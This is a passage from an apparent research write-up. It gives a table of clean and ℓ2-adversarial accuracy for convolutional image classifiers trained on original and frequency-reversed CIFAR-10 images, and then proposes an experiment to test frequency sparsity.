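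| Network | Accuracy after ordinary training, original → reversed | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack after adversarial training, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% → 87.4% | 50.2% → 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% → 88.7% | 52.4% → 37.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% → 91.2% | 54.9% → 42.3% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack falls by 13 to 15 percentage points. On MNIST, it changed by less than two points, rising in some cases and falling in others. The researchers did not tune the training settings for the reversed images, which could account for part of the loss on CIFAR-10. The rest would have to come from something in these networks that suits the usual arrangement of frequencies in photographs, such as pooling or short kernels.

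None of these experiments tests frequency sparsity itself, because they measure which frequencies a network is sensitive to, not how many it uses on a given image. Researchers could test it by measuring the band-by-band radii in fully connected networks and in convolutional networks with full-width kernels, trained on the same images. If only the data mattered, both types of network would have radius profiles of the same shape. If the linear penalty also applies to these convolutional networks, they should have small radii at a few frequencies and much larger ones elsewhere, and reversing the images should move those few frequencies without changing their number.
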